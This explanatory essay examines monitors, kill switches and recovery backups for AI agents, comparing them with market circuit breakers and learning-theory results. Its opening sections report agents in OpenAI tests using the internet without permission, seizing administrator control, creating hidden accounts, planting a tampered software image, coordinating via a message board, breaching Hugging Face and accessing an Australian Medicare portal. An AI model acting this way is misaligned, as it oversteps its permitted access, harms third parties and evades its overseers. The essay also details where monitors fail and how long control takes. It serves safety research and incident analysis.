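|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for each other on an internal server and using the internet without permission | The leaders of incident response were still unaware of the messages' significance in early July |
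| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After the server failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt version online; the tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion | It cut off network access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials |
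| 19–20 July | An alert at OpenAI, which staff linked to the Hugging Face attack a day later | OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding its systems |

OpenAI's final response came a week after the attack ended. OpenAI learned of the connection when it asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials, and Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in.

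The first breach of Hugging Face came two weeks after the alert of 27 June, which is ample time to stop a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alert as one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. Staff had detected the activity and knew which test it came from, but they did not treat it as a reason to intervene, possibly because a hacking test produces suspicious activity even when it goes as planned. If so, they lacked a clear line between permitted and forbidden hacking, which a faster alarm would not have provided.

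The intervention on 5 July was a real recovery, but it failed within days. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and by 8 July agents had internet access again. OpenAI had repaired the server but then assigned the same kind of agent to the same kind of task. The original Simplex avoided this problem by never returning control to the task policy after a takeover.

The repair also left the model unchanged. According to OpenAI, the model behind most of the attack had gone through part of its training while agents could exchange messages on the server, and some of the training tasks had rewarded agents for exploring systems they weren't supposed to touch. On 8 July, agents running this model started a new message board. Restoring a server from a clean copy doesn't remove habits that a model has already learned from it. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of this model and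 others derived from it.

Some effects outlasted the agents that caused them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. From 9 July, agents had also replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's storage with their own, which would have run when another test loaded it. OpenAI found no evidence that any test loaded it.

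### How much time was there?

The agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, and in under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Their last recorded action was at 14:14 on 13 July, 46 hours after the first command. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's longer report, the security team had already cut network access by then. Several security tools had produced signals during the attack, but nobody had put them together or raised their priority.

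Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that, during the recovery, the company tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial language models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to a model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A gate on one system can therefore lengthen R for another, unless the defenders have arranged an alternative beforehand. The attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

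OpenAI has also set itself deadlines. Its new monitors read a model's actions and the reasoning it writes down before acting, and should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, D + S is an hour, not counting the time before the monitor finds anything.

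A backup that took an hour to take over would have been too late for part of the attack. An agent first obtained confidential settings from a Hugging Face machine at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, working Hugging Face credentials were on the agents' message board, and stopping the first agent would not have kept agents in other tests from using them.

OpenAI argues that the new monitoring would have detected much earlier activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. If so, an hour is short enough. The claim is plausible because the agents had been breaking rules for days. But OpenAI made it after the incident, which it had already used to improve its methods for finding such behaviour. A page would also have helped only if the staff had reacted differently from their colleagues on 27 June.

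The report gives no false-alarm rate. OpenAI's later review of past incidents covered billions of agent runs. At one false alarm per million runs, a billion runs would produce 1,000 false alarms, each with a 30-minute deadline. Staff who face that many may start to dismiss them, and a rule that pauses everything automatically would often interrupt harmless work.

Switching was also slow. OpenAI began containment on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still in use. It is now developing tools that can stop tests across the whole company by type of task or agent. In a car, S is the fraction of a second the brakes take to engage, which engineers can measure in advance, but when a company runs many copies of a model in different places, S also includes the time it takes to find them all.

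Hugging Face rebuilt the machines and replaced the credentials, and it found no tampering with the models and software packages that its customers use. But agents had already read five customer datasets that appeared to be connected with the test and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, and the company could not undo those disclosures. The damage was modest partly because the agents were looking for test solutions. An agent trying to destroy data with the same access might have done so long before anyone intervened.

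### Access to Australia's Medicare portal

An earlier incident came to light only after the Hugging Face attack. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending obtained non-public data from a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from documents that the Australian government released on 23 November. In Australian time:

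- On 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m., the agent got into the portal. It was still 18 June in UTC.
- By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during its review of old runs.
- On 10 September, after another 29 days, OpenAI emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, uses for tips from the public.
- On 11 September, about 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's security team saw it.

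All of the agent's access took place within about an hour, so a backup that took over on a later day would have had nothing to stop. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, deleted data or kept its access. That left little to repair apart from the weakness in the portal. If the agent had copied patient records, earlier notice would at least have let the agency warn people sooner.

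The 29-day wait had a different cause from the first 54 days. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Designers of a monitor face the same choice when they set its threshold, because waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but uses up time that the recovery may need. Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email.

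Information Age reports that Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites, but the company told the same inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government sites.

### Incidents that nobody hears about

We cannot tell from these cases how often a backup arrives in time, because successful interventions rarely become news. If OpenAI's staff had stopped the test on 27 June, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened, and few people outside the company would have heard of the alert. Suppose monitors fail to stop ten dangerous runs in a year, and all ten become public as serious incidents. The public would not know whether there were 1,000 dangerous runs, in which case the monitors stopped 99% of them, or 20, in which case they stopped half.

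Other incidents stay hidden because nobody has detected them. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face attack led it to search its old records. The search covers about 50 petabytes, and OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search goes back to November 2025. Earlier incidents would have to be found some other way.

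The disclosed cases also arose under unusual conditions. The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers, some of their tasks may have been impossible, and OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its standard setup for coding agents could reduce attempts to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of their earlier rate, and that a second model, which reviews risky actions before they take effect, would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. This second model is a gate. It may stop an attack that needs many steps by blocking only a few of them, but because it misses some dangerous actions, it offers less protection when a single irreversible call can do the harm. Customers also run far more agents than a laboratory does in one test, so a much lower rate can still produce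 many incidents.

Most of the evidence about detection and repair comes from the companies involved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, covers 26 June to 13 July, ending a week before OpenAI began containment.

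METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let outside researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To measure how well backups work, the companies would also have to record the runs they stopped in time, including when the first alert came, when the agent stopped, and what it would probably have done next.

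## What have automatic halts and kill switches done in financial markets?

AI companies publish little about the dangerous runs they stop in time, but trading halts on stock exchanges are public whether or not they do any good. US exchanges introduced automatic halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, so markets provide a long record of how automatic backups perform outside the control of physical systems. Here the task policies are traders and their programs, and the recovery policy is usually to stop trading.

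### What each tool stops

In a *trading halt*, an exchange suspends trading in a share, for example because the company is about to announce important news. A *circuit breaker* is a halt that starts automatically when prices move by more than a set amount. A *kill switch* stops a single firm's system from sending new orders and usually cancels its unfilled orders.

Halts and kill switches don't change what traders already own or owe. Suppose a faulty program orders 10,000 shares at £50 and has bought 6,000 when someone presses the kill switch. The switch cancels the order for the other 4,000, but the firm still owns £300,000 of shares it didn't want, and loses £30,000 if the price falls by 10%. It has to trade again to get rid of them, which it can't do during a halt.

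| Tool | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trading halt or circuit breaker | Trades in one share or a whole market | Existing positions, and trading in other markets |
| Kill switch | One firm's new and unfilled orders | That firm's positions, and everyone else's trading |
| Cancelling completed trades | The exchange of money and shares | Whatever people did because of the trade |

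### Five seconds in the Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. That increase would make such a program try to sell nearly eight times as fast, even if most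 of the volume came from other traders who were also trying to exit their positions.

By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the price had fallen by 5.1%. Unfilled buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds.

The pause is meant to prevent a chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that sets off the next one. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade. When trading resumed, the price stabilised, and it rose by 6.4% in the 23 minutes after its low.

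CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting traders supply the missing buy orders, although it has an interest in saying so. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee also concluded that the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price ahead of slower traders. They recommend more pauses of this kind, which temporarily remove the advantage of being a few milliseconds faster, with an auction to restart trading after each one.

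This is only one pause, and nobody can know what would have happened without it. Circuit breakers act only after an extreme move, and a fall caused by a temporary shortage of buyers might have reversed anyway. Still, the timing suggests that the pause helped, since the price had been falling for 13 minutes and stopped falling almost as soon as trading resumed.

The pause covered only the futures. Some individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini had started to recover, because there were few buyers for the sell orders, which included many stop-losses. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., traders completed more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash* reports that some shares sold for a penny or less and others for as much as $100,000.

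### Cancelling the extreme trades

The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. This compensation could leave a trader worse off than if the cancelled trade had never happened. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 shares at $10 during the crash, down from $40 at 2:40, and immediately resold them at $30. If the cutoff for cancelling trades is 60% below the 2:40 price, the exchange cancels the purchase, which was 75% below, but not the sale, which was 25% below. The trader now has to deliver 1,000 shares that they no longer own. If the price has returned to $40, replacing them costs $40,000, so the trader loses $10,000 on a deal that had seemed to earn $20,000.

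A trader who can't predict which trades will stand has a reason to stay out of a crash, which is when the market most needs buyers. CME Group therefore asked for uniform standards for cancelling trades, set in advance. In a CFTC transcript (2010), an official tells a joint advisory committee that the SEC had approved clearer cancellation rules and a trial in which exchanges paused trading in a single share if its price moved by more than 10% in five minutes. The trial partly filled a gap left by the E-Mini pause, which had not stopped trading in individual shares.

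### Knight Capital's attempt to fix its router

Two years later, a fault at a single firm, Knight Capital, showed how a recovery can go wrong. The firm handled about 10% of all trading in US shares. On 1 August 2012 it sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

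Knight's order router took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had filled the whole amount. The router ran on eight servers. In late July, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. Orders for this programme carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once activated a function named Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it.

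A technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth, where the flag still activated the old Power Peg function. Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without testing Power Peg again. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders for customer requests that Knight had already filled.

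Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up with a net $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the companies and had sold a net $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74, which it would have to buy back.

Knight's staff looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This made the problem worse. Those servers still contained Power Peg and the incoming orders still carried the flag, so the seven servers, which had been working correctly, began behaving like the eighth.

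The staff based their recovery action on a wrong understanding of the system. Their mistake was reasonable because a fault that appears on the first day of new software usually comes from that software, and going back to the previous version is a standard remedy. But the previous version had been safe only because no orders carried the flag, and orders still carried it after Knight rolled back the servers. A monitor that tested the rollback on July's orders would have found nothing wrong.

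Knight's staff would have needed to know much less to disconnect the router from the market, because that would have stopped the orders whichever server was at fault. The firm had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and the SEC concluded that Knight's staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight also had enough warning. From 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

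Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block an order. The monitoring screen didn't display account limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's net positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic $2 million limit would have taken effect in less than a second.

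### Rules that require a way to stop

Knight was already subject to the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 to prevent such losses by brokers with direct access to exchanges. The rule requires controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that these controls comply.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and found them sufficient. It had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In a smaller incident that October, one trading desk kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The loss could have prompted Knight to consider a router malfunction, but it changed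 the system involved without checking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* takes the order to mean that brokers should have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally, which comes close to requiring a kill switch.

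EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they are connected to. They must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, which shortens the search for the source of a fault. A similar search took OpenAI days when it had to find every running copy of a model.

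This requirement covers only unexecuted orders, so it would not have closed the positions Knight had already taken. Even if Knight had pressed a reliable kill switch after one minute, it would still have held about $150 million of unwanted positions, assuming it built them up at the average pace. If it had lost the same proportion on these as on its actual positions, it would have lost about $10 million instead of $460 million.

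### Rushing to sell before a halt

China's experience raised a different concern, that a backup might help cause the event it is meant to stop. At the start of 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker for its whole stock market. According to MIT Sloan, the threshold was a 5% move, prices reached it on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities soon abolished the circuit breaker. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied those two days, 4 and 7 January, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. They found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with what people know.

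One possible explanation is the *magnet effect*, in which the threshold pulls prices towards it. Investors can't sell during a halt, so those who expect one and might need to sell later that day have a reason to sell now, and each sale brings the halt closer.

Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of a market in which investors trade to share risk. They found that a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile, and that this makes them more likely to reach the threshold. A simple calculation gives a sense of how strong the effect can be. If a price moves at random with no trend, the chance that it falls by d or more at some point before the close is

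P = 2Φ(−d/s),

where s is the standard deviation of the price change by the close, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the market is one percentage point above the threshold and s is also one point. The chance of a halt is then about 32%. If fear of the halt doubles s to two points, the chance rises to about 62%, although nothing has happened to the companies whose shares are trading.

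Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) report in the published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that their analysis of market data supports the model. The magnet effect is hard to isolate because a market that gets close to its threshold is usually falling quickly for some other reason. Bad news alone could produce heavy trading and large price swings just before a halt. We therefore can't tell from the two days in China how much of the fall the circuit breaker caused.

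There is also a good argument for circuit breakers. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare some crashes to bank runs, in which people rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. Investors might keep their shares if they knew others would too, and a halt can interrupt the rush to sell. But Bongaerts and colleagues also call circuit breakers poorly understood and identify economic conditions in which they do more harm than good.

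Chen and colleagues likewise find that a halt can be helpful or harmful overall. According to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), the effect depends on why investors trade. A halt blocks useful trades if investors are mostly trying to share risk, but it can protect them from their own mistakes if they are mostly speculating irrationally.

The effects of the E-Mini pause and the Chinese halts are consistent with each other. Being unable to sell for five seconds hardly matters to an ordinary investor, so few people would rush to sell before such a pause. The E-Mini was also short of buyers, and a few seconds were enough for some to return. A longer halt gives people more time to think, but also a stronger reason to sell before it starts.

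A backup for an AI agent could provoke a similar rush. Suppose the furniture shop has £5,000 in the bank and £20,000 in advance payments from customers, and its backup suspends refunds once the balance falls below £1,000. A customer who learns of this rule has good reason to ask for a refund today, and each refund brings the suspension closer.

The designers have to allow for this rush when they set their bounds on human behaviour, even if none of the customers is hostile like the supplier who triggers a negotiator's retreat on purpose.

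### What markets have that most other settings lack

These mixed results came from a setting that suits automatic backups unusually well. CME could stop all trading in the E-Mini because every contract passed through its computers. Even so, the disorder continued in individual shares, which traded elsewhere. An agent that sends emails, publishes code and signs contracts acts through many unrelated services, and no operator can pause them all.

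Markets also produce numbers that a monitor can use. An exchange can set a threshold at a 5% fall, and a broker can cap a position at $2 million, but a breach of trust has no such measure. Even prices are an imperfect guide. A share can fall 10% because of a software fault or because the company is about to go bankrupt. A halt may help in the first case, but in the second it only delays an unavoidable fall.

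Finally, an exchange can cancel a completed trade even if one side objects, because both sides accepted its rules before they traded. Nobody has similar authority to undo a sent email or the disclosure of a secret. Even in markets this power has limits, and it did not save Knight from its loss. Knight's orders helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, enough to hurt other traders, but most of these moves were far below the 60% threshold used to cancel trades in 2010.

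## What does theory prove about recovery when some mistakes are permanent?

In most learning, somebody makes a mistake, sees the result and does better next time. China, for example, could abolish its stock market circuit breaker after two bad days because the market was still operating. After a permanent mistake, there may be no chance to do better. Several theorems describe what an agent or its monitor can still achieve when such mistakes are possible.

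### Two unlabelled buttons

Suppose a machine has two buttons. One starts the machine, which then earns £100 a day for ever, and the other destroys it. A learner has to press one, with nothing to indicate which is which.

Suppose a learner must press one of two buttons, knowing only that one of them is a trap that destroys the machine. If it presses the left button with probability p, it destroys the machine with probability p when the left button is the trap and 1 − p when the right one is. At least one of these probabilities is ½ or more, so no way of choosing beats chance in both cases. A more intelligent learner would do no better, because there is no evidence to reason from. A monitor with the same information can't tell which press to block, and no recovery policy can help after the wrong press. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and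 colleagues, 2025) calls a version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

If the learner may also leave both buttons alone, it can keep the machine intact, but it will never earn anything.

The problem is easy if the wrong button only breaks the machine for a day. The learner loses £100 once and presses the other button from then on. Its average loss over T days is £100/T a day, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. If the wrong button breaks the machine permanently, a learner that guesses has an expected loss of £50 a day, however long it runs.

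### Why ordinary guarantees assume that mistakes can be repaired

Learning theorists usually measure a learner by its *regret*, the gap between what it earned and what a good reference policy would have earned. A typical theorem shows that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. A learner that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds does very well by this standard. The standard is reasonable if each mistake costs a pound, but not if a single mistake can kill a patient.

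Such theorems therefore need an assumption that limits the damage from one mistake. Some assume that the learner returns to its starting point at regular intervals, as in a video game. Others assume that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious method compares the learner with the best that any policy could do from the state the learner has already reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that a learner in "Hell" counts as successful by this standard, because every action there is equally bad.

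Another approach is to give the learner knowledge in advance, such as a policy already known to be safe. Simplex does this, since engineers work out where the backup succeeds before they let the untrusted controller run.

### An agent that can ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that starts without such knowledge but can ask a mentor. In each of T rounds, the agent observes a situation x. It either picks an action itself or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the payoffs:

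μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Small risks compound quickly in such a product. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting through each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them. The regret here is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as T grows, which is much stricter than requiring the average regret per round to approach zero. They also want the agent to become self-sufficient, so the share of rounds in which it asks the mentor for help should approach zero.

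The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It never observes the payoffs, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely doesn't find out how likely a crash was.

The mentor follows a fixed policy and always answers before the agent has to act. The guarantees only compare the agent with this policy, which need not be the best one. If the mentor has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, an agent with almost no regret has about a 5% chance too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that in settings without a mentor that is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI at all.

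The agent must also be able to apply an answer to similar situations. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x. The assumption, called *local generalization*, is that for some number L,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

In words, if the agent reuses an answer that the mentor gave in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most L times the distance between x′ and the current situation. In medicine, for example, advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot. The distance has to reflect what matters for safety. An email with a price list attached and one with a customer list attached may have the same text apart from a file name, so a measure that compares only their text would put them much too close together.

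This assumption is essential. Suppose that every action except the mentor's is certain to cause catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent then can't reliably avoid catastrophe while rarely asking the mentor for help, even when the mentor's policy is otherwise easy to learn.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

Their main negative theorem applies even with local generalization. If the share of time steps on which an algorithm asks for help approaches zero, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1 as the number of steps, T, grows. A regret of 1 means that the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is certain to cause one. To avoid this worst case, an agent must keep asking for help on a share of steps that doesn't shrink to zero.

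The proof constructs an environment in which the algorithm fails. Each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The range is divided into f equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which action is perfectly safe there. The other action's risk is L/(2f) in the middle of the section and falls steadily to zero at the edges. Local generalization holds because the risk never jumps, but the agent can't use an answer about one section to work out which action is safe in the next.

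Suppose there are a million rounds, 100 questions and 10,000 sections, with L = 1. The agent never asks about at least 9,900 of the sections. In those it can only guess, so it picks the risky action in about 495,000 rounds. Each of these mistakes has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing catastrophe, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is about e^(−12.4), or four in a million.

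The proof needs more sections than the agent can ask about, but few enough that the mistakes add up to a large risk. With 100 sections, the agent could ask about each one. With a million, the mistakes would be so slight that even an agent that was wrong every time would have at least a 61% chance of survival. For g questions, the proof uses about √(gT) sections, which is 10,000 in this example. As T grows, there are too many sections to ask about, and the total risk still grows without limit.

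The theorem shows that every such algorithm fails in some environment, but ordinary environments may not be as patternless as the one in the proof, which gets more intricate as T grows.

### When the mentor's policy can be learned

In that environment, the mentor's answers followed no pattern from one section to the next. Plaut and colleagues prove a positive result for mentors whose policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn.

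One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of yes and no answers. Suppose a shop manager approves every refund up to a limit that the agent doesn't know. The class of such policies has a VC dimension of 1, because any single amount could be approved or refused, but no limit makes the manager approve £100 and refuse £50. The policies in the negative proof have a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which has no upper bound. The positive result holds if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are random enough that an adversary can't aim at exact points. If an adversary can choose every situation exactly, the theorem requires a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite.

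The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies and gives each a weight:

1. In a small share of rounds, chosen at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every candidate that would have acted differently.
2. In the other rounds, it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks at the action this candidate proposes.
3. If the situation is far from every recorded one in which the mentor took that action, it asks the mentor and records the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

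The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes. The distance check limits the harm from each mistake, because even a mistaken action is one that the mentor took in a similar situation. The proof multiplies the two limits and shows that the product approaches zero. It then counts the questions that the distance check can trigger. Their number depends on how many small regions are needed to cover all the situations.

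The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives bounds for a more general version. If a single number describes each situation, the number of mistakes over T rounds grows like T^(1/4) and the added risk from each falls like T^(−1/2), leaving out constants and logarithms. In a million rounds, that is about 32 mistakes with an added risk of 1 in 1,000 each, or roughly 3% in total. In a trillion rounds, it is 1,000 mistakes with an added risk of 1 in a million each, or 0.1% in total. The share of rounds with a question falls at the same rate as the total risk, from about 3% to 0.1%.

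These rates get much worse when describing a situation takes more numbers. With n numbers, the added risk and the share of questions both fall like T^(−1/(2n+2)). For n = 10, the share is still 53% after a million rounds, and halving it takes about four million times as many rounds. These are upper bounds, so an agent might do better in practice, but describing a software task usually takes far more than ten numbers.

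### Earning a reward as well

An agent could avoid catastrophe by copying a mentor who does nothing useful, so the 2025 paper also considers reward. The agent acts in a world that is never reset, where some changes are permanent. Regret is now the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus what the agent earned. An agent that triggers the trap therefore keeps falling behind a mentor who didn't, instead of counting as successful from then on.

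Plaut and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, the same algorithm's average regret and share of questions both approach zero. To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for worlds with permanent changes and infinitely many states.

The proof divides the regret into two parts, the loss from ending up in worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in those states. The first part can be bounded because the agent never observes payoffs. Its behaviour therefore can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe, so the earlier guarantee covers every definition that satisfies local generalization. Applying the guarantee to definitions that represent the chance of moving into particular sets of states shows that the agent is almost as likely as the mentor to be in any given set, and so earns almost as much. The total regret is at most (T + 1) × r, where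 r is the bound on added risk from the earlier guarantee. Since r shrinks as T grows, the average regret shrinks too.

With the two buttons, the agent would ask once and then earn £100 a day, but only if somebody knows which button is which. The agent must also observe the state completely, know which class of policies includes the mentor's, and measure similarity without error. Plaut and colleagues compare the last requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built, and say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

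### What a monitor can enforce by watching and stopping

Security researchers have studied a simpler arrangement, in which a monitor sees each step of a program just before it happens and can stop the run. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), proves that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*, meaning rules that some bad thing never happens. The argument has three steps:

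1. The monitor sees only the current run, so the rule must judge each run on its own, without reference to what the program might have done in other runs.
2. The monitor can't see the future, and the program might stop at any moment. It therefore can't let a run break the rule now in the hope that a later step will put things right.
3. The monitor has to intervene at some particular step, so every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

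For example, the monitor can enforce the rule "send no message after reading a file". It only has to record whether the program has read a file. If the program has, the monitor stops the run at the next attempt to send a message. In practice, somebody also has to identify every way the program could send a message.

A backup controller can't exactly enforce the rule that messages must reveal nothing about a secret. Suppose an agent at a furniture shop knows that a customer is in hospital and emails a courier, "Deliver on Tuesday." If the agent would have written the same about a customer at home, the courier learns nothing. If it would have written "Friday" instead, the email reveals the secret to anyone who knows the pattern. The record of this run is identical in both cases, because they differ only in what the agent would have written about a customer at home.

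The monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule, such as blocking all emails once the agent has read the customer's file. This rule also blocks emails that reveal nothing.

The second step of the argument also limits how useful stopping can be. A monitor that can only stop a run can enforce only rules that always allow stopping. In the database migration, it can enforce "never let two servers use different databases while the checkout is open" but not "always reopen the checkout", because an agent that stops halfway breaks the second rule.

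Schneider's theorem doesn't directly cover a monitor whose world model gives it information about possible futures. Schneider expected such information to make a monitor more powerful, but didn't establish by how much.

### Editing actions, and events that nobody can prevent

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) builds on Schneider's work and on research by Ligatti and others into monitors that can suppress and insert actions as well as stop a run.

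Editing lets a monitor enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Suppose every payment must eventually be recorded in the shop's accounts. The entry is still missing immediately after a payment, so a monitor that can only stop the run would have to forbid all payments. An editing monitor can hold the payment back until the agent submits the entry and then release both, so no payment goes out without an entry.

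This fails if the agent needs the bank's confirmation number to write the entry, because the bank sends the number only after receiving the payment. The monitor could instead let the payment through and write the entry itself, if it has access to the accounts. Likewise, a recovery policy can insert only actions that it has the authority and passwords to carry out.

Basin and colleagues themselves add a distinction between actions that a monitor can prevent and events that it can only observe. Time is the obvious example of the second kind. Consider two rules:

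- After a failure, nobody may log in for three minutes. A monitor can enforce this although it can't prevent the failure, because it can block the logins.
- The system must answer every request within three minutes. A monitor that can only stop the system can't enforce this. Stopping the system doesn't stop the clock, and the fourth minute arrives without an answer.

There is a proof that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold: a computer can check which partial runs comply, a run in which nothing has happened yet complies, and every violation occurs at an action the monitor could have prevented.

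One of their examples resembles a database saga, in which the system must respond to every failure by undoing all its earlier actions in reverse order before it does anything else. The monitor can enforce this rule if it can prevent failures, but if it can only observe them, a second failure during the undo breaks the rule and the monitor can do nothing about it. Designers have to allow for this in any real recovery, because the fault that triggered the undo may well happen again.

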